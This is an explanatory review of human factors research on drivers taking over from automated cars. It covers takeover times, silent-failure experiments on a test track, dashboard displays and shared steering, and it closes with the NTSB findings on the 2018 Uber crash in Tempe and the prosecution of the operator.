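A long time budget also has drawbacks, but drivers' slower response is a minor one. Liang and colleagues report an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which participants drove at 60 km/h. The last column is the difference between the first two.

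| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left after the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Increasing the warning time from 3 to 11 seconds made drivers take over 1.4 seconds later, but gave them 6.6 more seconds after taking over. Two other experiments, with warning times between 4 and 7.5 seconds, found that longer warnings hardly delayed takeover.

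A more serious worry is that a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows, reaching a peak and then slowly declining, but nobody has measured this curve. They expect safety to level off at a high value, so the decline would reflect losses in comfort and efficiency more than crashes. Even the loss of comfort may not apply to everyone, since older participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The evidence that too little time is dangerous is therefore much stronger than the evidence that too much is.

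The reviewers would like cars to adjust the warning time to each driver, by predicting how long that driver will need and adding a buffer. That could work for a motorway exit, where the car can choose when to ask the driver to take over. But the car can't give more than six seconds' warning of a wreck that its sensors detect only six seconds away.

### Why the average is a poor basis for design

A simple calculation shows how much an average can hide. Assume that individual takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Assume also that they follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form the familiar bell curve. This suits reaction times, which cannot fall below zero but are occasionally very long. The two parameters of the curve are

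σ = √ln(1 + 1.5² / 3²) = 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ² / 2 = 0.987

and the share of drivers who need longer than a time *t* is 1 − Φ((ln *t* − μ) / σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For seven seconds this gives 1 − Φ(2.03), or 2.1 per cent.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet acted | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% | 108 m |
| 5 s | 9.4% | 181 m |
| 7 s | 2.1% | 253 m |
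| 10 s | 0.3% | 361 m |
| 15 s | 0.01% | 542 m |

A time budget equal to the average would be too short for two drivers in five. Even with ten seconds, which one review of the experiments considered adequate, the driver would not yet have touched the controls in about 270 of every 100,000 takeovers, after the car had travelled 361 metres. These figures cover only the time to the driver's first action and include no buffer. Wrongly assuming a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would lead an engineer to expect only 0.4 per cent of drivers to need more than seven seconds.

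Takeover times vary more when their average is longer, which further increases the share of very slow drivers. If a distracting task doubled both the mean and the standard deviation, the share of drivers needing more than ten seconds would rise from 0.3 to 9.4 per cent.

The numbers are illustrative and least reliable at the slow end of the curve. A driver who has fallen asleep differs from the other drivers in more than takeover time. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot be used to determine which time budget is safe, because crashes depend on such extreme cases.

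Some human factors researchers therefore want car makers to design for a range of people, as furniture designers do. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) recommend covering drivers from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That is better than designing for the average driver, but it is a less suitable standard for cars than for furniture. In the example, the 95th percentile is 5.8 seconds, so if drivers were given that long, one in twenty would still be too slow. A car maker can accept that only if the car can also cope when nobody takes over.

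### Simulators and real roads

Most experiments put drivers under pressure, but many real handovers will be leisurely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when a voice said "please resume control". There was no obstacle, and the researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. According to Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, the median was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those reading a magazine. The slowest response, almost 26 seconds, came from a driver who was not reading. In the University of Southampton's *We're making driverless cars safer* (2017), Stanton predicted that people who had spent a couple of hours reading or answering e-mail would take longer.

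Eriksson, Banks and Stanton then repeated the experiment with twelve people in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. The median response time fell to 3.1 seconds, and the slowest response took 15.4 seconds. Real danger may have made people quicker, but the road drivers had also taken extra training and knew driver assistance systems. They could take over with a pedal, the wheel or a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The researchers think being on a real road explains most of the difference, because earlier comparisons of roads and simulators found effects of a similar size.

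They also report a correlation of 0.97 between road and simulator times and conclude that simulators are valid for comparing conditions. But the two groups were different people, and the researchers sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before correlating them. Any two lists sorted this way will correlate positively. The result shows that the two distributions had a similar shape, with a long tail in each, but it does not show that whatever slows drivers in a simulator slows them equally on a road.

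Pipkorn and colleagues studied what drivers see after a request to take over. Thirty Volvo employees drove in real traffic around Gothenburg in a Wizard-of-Oz car, which a person in the back could drive with a second wheel and pedals hidden from the participants. The participants could see this person, but the researchers had described them as a supervisor who would step in only if necessary. While the car appeared to drive itself, the participants could use their phones or read. Four times, a tone sounded and the words "Autopilot ending" appeared behind the steering wheel, with a shrinking red bar that counted down six seconds. To take over, the participants had to press two buttons on the wheel.

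When these people drove by hand, they looked at the road about 75 per cent of the time. During automated driving this dropped to 41 per cent, and one person looked away for about five minutes. One second after the takeover request, only 8 per cent of gazes were on the road, far fewer than just before it, because the request had made people look at the dashboard. Most of them looked there more than once. Attention to the road took about 15 seconds after the request to return to normal. The fourth request produced much the same pattern as the first.

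Such a driver can take over in good time by every usual measure and still miss a stationary car ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues staged no hazards, so they did not test whether this would happen, and people don't need to look at the road three-quarters of the time to notice a good deal. Their participants also knew that somebody in the back could intervene, which may have encouraged them to look away. But these limitations seem unlikely to explain the sudden drop after the request.

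Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 short recordings of everyday driving in which 364 drivers ended Level 2 assistance. Many of these drivers acted without a request, so there was no takeover time to measure. The researchers instead timed events from the moment the assistance switched off. In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to act before that moment.

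In 2,031 recorded cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. For each case, Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

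The reason is partly physical. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second is three seconds from a collision. That time keeps shrinking until the driver brakes hard enough to cut the closing speed by more than 3.3 metres per second every second (the closing speed squared, divided by the gap). Lighter braking helps, but the time to collision still shrinks for a while.

Drivers often take over when they see trouble developing, so the danger can't be blamed on the handover itself. The sample is also unusual, because all the recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driving system that can also record while the car's own assistance is driving, and its users are probably keener on technology than most. Still, these drivers were supposed to be watching, and even though many had already begun to act, the gap usually kept closing dangerously for a moment. A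 Level 3 driver who has just looked up from a book would need at least as much room.

### Designing the request

A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a message on the dashboard. In the few studies that compared types of warning directly, sound or vibration shortened takeover times by about 1.4 seconds compared with a visual message alone. Other experiments found smaller gains. In one by Yoon and colleagues (2019), reported by Liang and colleagues, participants watching a video took 2.42 seconds to take over with a visual message, 2.23 with a sound and 2.18 with a vibration. Combining the visual message with vibration cut the time to 1.88 seconds, and adding sound as well did not reduce it further.

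A car at 130 km/h covers 18 metres in half a second, so saving that time is worthwhile. But once a request includes a sound or a vibration, refining the signal seems to help less than keeping devices out of drivers' hands. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a fixed screen instead. They also favour longer-range sensors over new kinds of warning.

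The position of the message also matters. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest projecting it onto the windscreen, so that drivers look towards the road when they read it. In the Athens analysis, takeover times were about 15 per cent shorter with such head-up displays. However, a driver can still stare at the message instead of the traffic behind it. Signals that indicate the direction of the hazard, such as a vibration on one side of the seat, did not shorten takeover times in Zhang's analysis. They might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre, which takeover times do not measure.

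Cars can also inform drivers before anything goes wrong. In an experiment by Beller and colleagues (2013), drivers responded to an automation failure 1.1 seconds faster on average when the car showed how reliable its automation currently was. With a staged warning, the car first prompts the driver to watch the road and later to take over. The simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover* (2022) tested a request to monitor the road, issued 30 seconds before the takeover. Drivers took about 2 seconds to look at the road after the takeover request if they had not received the earlier one, but most took half a second or less if they had, presumably because many were already looking.

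Staged warnings let the driver put down the phone and study the traffic while the car is still driving safely, but the car must identify the problem early. To give 30 seconds' notice at 130 km/h, it must do so more than a kilometre ahead. This is possible for exits and roadworks on its map. A crash scene just beyond a bend may leave time only for the final request, and the system issues no request for a failure it does not detect.

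## Failures without warning: test-track and simulator experiments

When a Level 2 system fails silently, the driver gets no takeover request and has to work out for herself that something is wrong and that she has to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, describes three experiments on whether drivers manage this after half an hour in a car that drives almost faultlessly. When the car did not brake for an obstacle, more than a quarter of the drivers hit it, although nearly all of them were looking at the road.

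### The Volvo experiments

All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg and followed another XC90, which a robot drove at up to 70 km/h. The test car steered itself and kept its distance precisely, and there was no other traffic. The participants' job was to supervise the car, and they could steer or brake at any time.

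After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a balloon shaped like a stationary car or a full garbage bag. The driver of the test car then had about three seconds before reaching it. An attentive driver could have spotted the object earlier, in a bend, where it came into view about 11 seconds before the test car reached it and stayed visible for about three seconds until the lead car hid it again.

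In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip, but asked them to supervise it. This car braked for the balloon by itself. Six drivers steered around the balloon, and only one of them acted before the car braked. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one had gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the balloon appeared and pressed the accelerator when later asked to brake.

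The researchers then tried to make drivers more attentive and better informed, and stopped the car from braking for the object. In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility. A message appeared if they looked away for 3.4 seconds straight or for most of a 12-second period. In the third experiment, 60 drivers had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days before the drive. They learned that the car did not detect objects on the road, and watched videos of situations where they would have to brake or steer. Half of them also received reminders to hold the wheel.

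| Instructions | Reminders | Object | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

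Of these 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) crashed. The differences between the groups could have been due to chance. The reminders did get drivers to watch the road and hold the wheel. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers who received them looked at the road 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. Of the nine drivers who were required to hold the wheel and crashed, seven were holding it.

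The training seems to have added little benefit beyond the manual. The total number of crashes that the instructions prevented cannot be estimated from these experiments, because the drivers with the least information had a car that braked for them, leaving no crash rate for uninstructed drivers as a comparison.

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) uses the term "silent failure" only for malfunctions. The term would therefore not cover a car missing a garbage bag that it was never designed to detect, although the driver gets no warning in either case.

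### Seeing the hazard and acting on it

Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Others said they had trusted the car or thought it was in control. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced them more than what they had learned about the car's limits.

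Expecting the car to avoid an obstacle is a different problem from inattention and needs a different remedy. An alarm can bring a driver's eyes back to the road if she misses the garbage bag because she is looking at the scenery. But a driver who expects the car to steer around the bag is already looking at it, and an eye-tracking camera records much the same thing as it would for a driver who is about to swerve.

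Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* by going back to the videos of the same 76 drivers. They timed when each driver first showed surprise (for example, by stretching to see further down the road), touched the wheel and began to steer. They also compared drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The times in the table are medians, counted back from the moment the car reached the object.

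| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s before | 7.3 s before |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Began to steer | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

The two groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the trusting drivers waited longer before acting. At 70 km/h, the trusting drivers began to steer about 21 metres from the object, and the others about 37 metres. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers act when an object grows in their field of view faster than they expect. A driver who expects the car to brake or swerve would therefore wait longer to act.

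The link with trust is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because drivers rated their trust after the event. Those who had just driven into a garbage bag without steering may have explained this to themselves as trust in the car. Trust also cannot be the whole explanation, because more than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object.

Inattention probably contributed as well. Tivesten and colleagues (2019), cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Ten of the 21 also said they had not noticed the object until the lead car swerved, although their eyes had been on the road when it was visible in the bend. Some may have looked at the object without taking it in. Trust may therefore have made drivers watch less during the trip and also made them wait when the object appeared.

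A newer experiment found a similar delay in drivers who had less reason to expect help. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues had 48 people drive through simulated city streets, both by hand and with hands-off Level 2 assistance. The researchers told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. When a pedestrian stepped into the road or an oncoming car turned across it, drivers looked at the hazard about equally early in both modes. But with the assistance on, they began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1 second later, and a car at the 30 mph limit travels about 13 metres in a second.

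The drivers had their hands and feet away from the controls, and moving them takes time. Lee and colleagues also point out that drivers normally coordinate their steering with what they see, and that automation interrupts this link. A false belief about the car therefore does not easily explain the delay between seeing a hazard and acting on it, and correcting drivers' expectations may remove only part of that delay.

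### Whether hands on the wheel help

Many Level 2 systems remind drivers to hold the wheel, but the Volvo experiments provide little evidence that requiring this helps drivers avoid an obstacle in the lane. Drivers who had to hold the wheel began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and trained drivers who did not have to began 1.6 seconds before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to.

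The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a useful effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in crash rates runs from 16 percentage points fewer crashes with hands on the wheel to 29 points more. The result shows that holding the wheel is not enough to prevent crashes, but it could still make them less likely.

Keeping their hands on the wheel seems to help drivers a great deal in a different kind of failure. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) tested what drivers did when a Level 2 car began to drift out of its lane without warning. Those with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. Every driver in the hands-on group acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

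These results are compatible. A driver holding the wheel may feel that the steering has gone wrong, or may correct a drift almost by reflex. But when a garbage bag appears in the lane, the steering feels the same as it has for the past half hour, so holding the wheel gives the driver no warning.

A warning helped drivers avoid obstacles. In a second test-track experiment, Pipkorn used a car that drivers did not have to supervise and that asked them to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. All of them took over and avoided a collision. The request both gave drivers extra time and told them it was their turn to act, so the experiment cannot show which one helped.

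### Predicting responses to a steering failure

To judge how dangerous a silent failure would be, engineers need to predict how late drivers will respond. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues developed a mathematical model to do this for steering failures. Participants supervised a simulated car as it drove around a bend in 15-second trials. During each trial, the researchers added a constant error to the steering, so the car drifted towards the edge of the road, faster when the error was larger. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

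The model starts from the time available, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver did nothing. For a driver with no other task, the average time left at the moment of takeover is approximately

time left = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available

and the driver's reaction time is the time available minus the time left. The formula gives these examples:

| Time available | Reaction time | Time left at takeover |
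|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.95 s | 1.05 s |
| 5 s | 2.87 s | 2.13 s |
| 8 s | 4.79 s | 3.21 s |

When the vehicle drifts gently, drivers react more slowly but still have more time left when they react, just as they do when a takeover request comes early. Each extra second available adds only 0.36 seconds to the safety margin, because drivers react 0.64 seconds later. Mole and colleagues think drivers may add up the error they see over time. A small error that lasts would then prompt the same response as a large one that has only just appeared.

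In some trials, participants also had to listen for certain letters and count them. This task reduced the time left by about a tenth of a second and made their steering corrections about 12 per cent weaker than those of undistracted drivers in equally urgent situations. A driver who is listening to something else may therefore respond later and less firmly.

In the model, about 61 per cent of the variation in responses came from differences between responses by the same person, and about 35 per cent from differences between people. Excluding slow drivers would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a driver who reacts quickly to one failure may react slowly to another.

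The participants left the road only nine times in the whole experiment, but every trial contained a steering error, so unlike ordinary drivers, they knew that the automation would fail and that correcting it was their job. In Volvo's second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after about 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car took between 8 and 18 seconds to steer itself back. Even after this incident, five drivers hit the garbage bag a quarter of an hour later. The model by Mole and colleagues describes how quickly people respond when they accept that they must, so it probably overestimates how quickly they respond when they are still waiting for the car to correct itself. Even so, it predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

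### What the test track leaves uncertain

The event that Volvo staged is realistic. In San Antonio in 2024, a Ford with Level 2 assistance hit a stationary car after the car ahead swerved away. The consequences on the track were less realistic, because the participants knew they were in an experiment, a test leader sat behind them, and the obstacle was soft. Some of those who hit the garbage bag said a collision in a controlled test would probably not be dangerous. Two of the five in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Few people would make that decision in front of a real stationary car, so the experiments may overstate how many drivers would fail to act.

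The short exposure could bias the result in either direction. Over months of use, each uneventful trip may strengthen a car owner's belief that the system can handle anything. But the owner may also see it brake late or miss a lane marking, and learn to watch it more closely. A half-hour drive behind a single car on an empty track cannot show which effect is stronger.

The 28 per cent figure is the share of drivers who hit an obstacle in one difficult situation that the experimenters had arranged, and it does not measure how often such situations occur. It matters because it shows that attentive, instructed people can fail to act, and even a much lower rate would be a problem in a system that millions of people use.

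### Showing what the car perceives

If drivers crash because they expect the wrong thing from the car, one remedy is to show them what it has detected or is about to do. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this in a driving simulator with 48 people who were familiar with driver assistance. A simulated head-up display added information to the driver's view of the road, in one of four versions:

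- no added information;
- coloured boxes around the road users and objects that the car had detected;
- a green line showing the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping;
- the boxes and the line together.

Half of the participants drove in daylight and half at night, so there were six people for each combination of display and lighting. Everyone experienced six silent failures, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The car gave no alarm, but the displays contained a clue, either a missing box around the pedestrian or a green line that ran through where the pedestrian was walking.

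The researchers recorded whether drivers took over and how long before the collision they did so. They also measured brain and muscle activity, and after each event they asked drivers how aware of the situation they had been and how much they trusted the system. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures in the analysis. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. On average, drivers acted 0.6 seconds closer to the collision at night than by day, and 1.1 seconds closer when something had initially hidden the hazard.

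The displays did affect what drivers reported. Boxes alone raised reported awareness by 0.6 points compared with no display (the average rating across the experiment was 5.2). Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points, and showing both the path and the boxes raised it by 20.8 (the average rating was 46). Drivers who saw both reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the combined display was too crowded.

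Wang and colleagues then looked for an indirect effect. Drivers reported greater awareness with each of the three displays, and those who reported greater awareness were more likely to take over successfully. They infer that the displays help drivers by helping them understand the situation. But the drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been alert. The trust ratings in the Volvo experiments have the same weakness.

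The increase in trust is a reason for caution, since every driver who crashed in the Volvo experiments had reported high trust. The planned path made people trust a car that was repeatedly failing, and it was not shown to directly improve takeovers. Boxes look more promising because they raised awareness without significantly raising trust. But drivers still have to notice when a box is missing, and people are bad at watching for rare signals like this. A single simulator session with six failures also cannot show whether drivers would still look for missing boxes after months of correct ones.

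According to *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), sharing the car's view of the situation with drivers in complex city traffic led them to switch off the automation less often, without delaying their takeovers. This is an improvement if they had been switching it off needlessly, but it would be a loss if some of those interventions had prevented a crash whose risk the car had not detected.

### Steering together

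Victor and colleagues recommend that car makers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Shared control is meant to keep the driver in charge by having her and the car steer at the same time. A motor turns the wheel towards the car's calculated path, and the driver feels this force through her hands. She can follow it or push against it to take a different line, without switching the system on or off. Because she never stops steering, she has less reason to assume that the car will manage alone, and her hands are already on the wheel when the automation fails.

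Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers probably need to apply at least some steering force, rather than just rest their hands on the wheel, to stay in the loop during long periods of assistance.

A simulator experiment with 91 people supports the broader idea of keeping the driver driving. All participants did a visual memory task during the trip. Some supervised automation, some drove without it, and others drove with automation as a backup for moments of distraction. Those who supervised looked away more and failed to respond to more hazards than either other group. The backup alternated with the driver more than it steered alongside her, so the experiment supports shared control only indirectly.

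In shared control, the car can also correct the driver. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts unsafe steering and pedal use in the first seconds after a handover, so that a car could step in. The model updates its estimates of the driver's perception, sensitivity to risk and delay as the driver acts. In tests with 41 people, it identified more of the dangerous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that did not adapt. The researchers did not test whether joint steering prevents crashes.

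The main objection to shared control is that the car may resist the driver's steering when the car is wrong. If the car has not detected the garbage bag, its steering motor will pull towards the centre of the lane while the driver tries to swerve, and software that corrects unusual steering may treat the swerve as an error. A motor weak enough to overpower easily would reduce this danger, but it would also give less help to a driver who has looked away in a bend.

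## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a paid monitor who was not watching

Companies that develop driverless cars usually begin road tests with an employee at the wheel to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. This operator ought to be a better backup than a car owner, because she is trained and paid to do the job and knows that the system is unfinished. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent about a third of the drive looking down and looked up about a second before the impact.

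The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's sensor data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but during the tests its operators had much the same job as a Level 2 driver.

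### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation, on the car's left, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. It was dark, but the street lights were on and nothing blocked the view between her and the car. The table combines the system's data with the video of Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the car or the operator did |
|---|---|---|
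| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around it |
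| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The system detected an emergency and held back its braking for one second |
| 1 | | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turned the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already lost some speed, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

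The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. It predicted paths by combining an object's past positions with a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each either stationary or about to travel along its lane.

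The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and could measure their movement. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to anticipate people crossing outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to watch for them and operators told the NTSB that they often saw people do this.

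### The delay before emergency braking

Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so its engineers programmed a one-second delay, which they called action suppression, for any hazard that required hard braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real. The system did not alert her when the delay began.

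If the car could then still avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, the system braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. The NTSB criticised this design because it left the operator as the main protection in the most urgent cases.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how close the case was. When the system detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22.3 metres to go. To stop in that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of

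19.3² / (2 × 22.3) = 8.4 m/s²

Uber's braking limit was 7 m/s². Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. If its brakes had reached full force instantly, it could have stopped just short of Herzberg.

Brakes take time to build up force, and Uber had also limited how quickly its system could apply them. At the permitted rate of 5 m/s³, the system would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped little, because with both limits in place the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. At the rate of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

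The operator had more time than the software did. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car was leaving a bend when its radar first detected her, so even a careful driver might not have been looking towards her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's. The estimate is conservative, since a car braking at 9 m/s² from 44 mph stops in about 21 metres, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking.

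Still, looking at the road might not have been enough. Some drivers in the Volvo experiments saw the obstacle but waited for the car to avoid it. Uber told its operators to intervene when a collision was truly imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something, which could have encouraged them to wait too.

Vasquez responded well when the system warned her. About 19 minutes before the crash, it sounded an alert because it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. She recorded the event on the car's tablet and switched the system back on. That handover resembled the ones in the takeover experiments, with a clear request and no emergency. When the system failed to recognise Herzberg, it gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond.

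### How Uber came to depend on one person

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched off this feature whenever it was driving the car. According to both companies, the radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted.

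Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car's speed was close to the 43 mph limit for the pedestrian function. But in a British test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed down greatly. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

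Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one in the autumn of 2017. Before then, the employee at the wheel watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. This allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

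Vasquez began her training as the second person and switched to working alone in October 2017. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It also removed someone who might have seen Herzberg, or whose presence might have reminded the operator to watch.

The work was monotonous. Vasquez was on her second lap that evening of an 11.2-mile loop that she had already completed 73 times with the system driving. Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. On the first lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times.

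The NTSB calls this automation complacency, a form of overreliance that develops because a system rarely fails. Vigilance also declines during a single watch, but months of uneventful laps are a more plausible influence here than half an hour of boredom. The car's video shows Vasquez putting a phone in the centre console about 15 minutes before she set off, so whatever she intended to do with it, she had decided before she spent any time watching the road that night.

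Uber could have discovered the problem, because a camera recorded every operator. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anybody had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and at the end of 2017 Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance.

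Uber's test division also had no safety department. Its head of operations served as safety manager but had no background in the field.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system because her personal phone was distracting her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, when the methamphetamine in her blood had probably impaired her judgement.

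### The prosecution of the operator

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Because of this conflict of interest, they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons. She also thought the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what had happened, and advised the police to have an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. Clearing Uber removed the conflict, so the case went back to Maricopa County.

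Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its test programme in Arizona (Meyer, 2019). In 2020, Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

The case against her relied heavily on the claim that she had been watching a television programme, *The Voice*. Records from the streaming company show that her account was playing a programme throughout the drive, but they cannot show whether she was watching or only listening. The camera did not show what was at the bottom of the console.

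In *Demand For Dismissal*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), argued that she had only been listening, which they said Uber allowed and even encouraged as a way of staying alert. By their account, her personal phone was on the passenger seat, and she was looking down at a work phone on which Uber required her to follow messages from headquarters. If so, Uber had given her another task that took her eyes off the road.

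The lawyers' letter is advocacy, and it contradicts Vasquez's first account to the NTSB. In that account, she said her personal phone was in her purse, the work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it. Both accounts are consistent with her looking down.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, so no jury decided between these versions. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation, required her to pay restitution and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. Uber never faced criminal charges.

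### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already used the Tempe crash as an example of how blame falls on the nearest person when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that an operator with only limited control over a system can likewise absorb the moral and legal blame for an accident, protecting the system's reputation.

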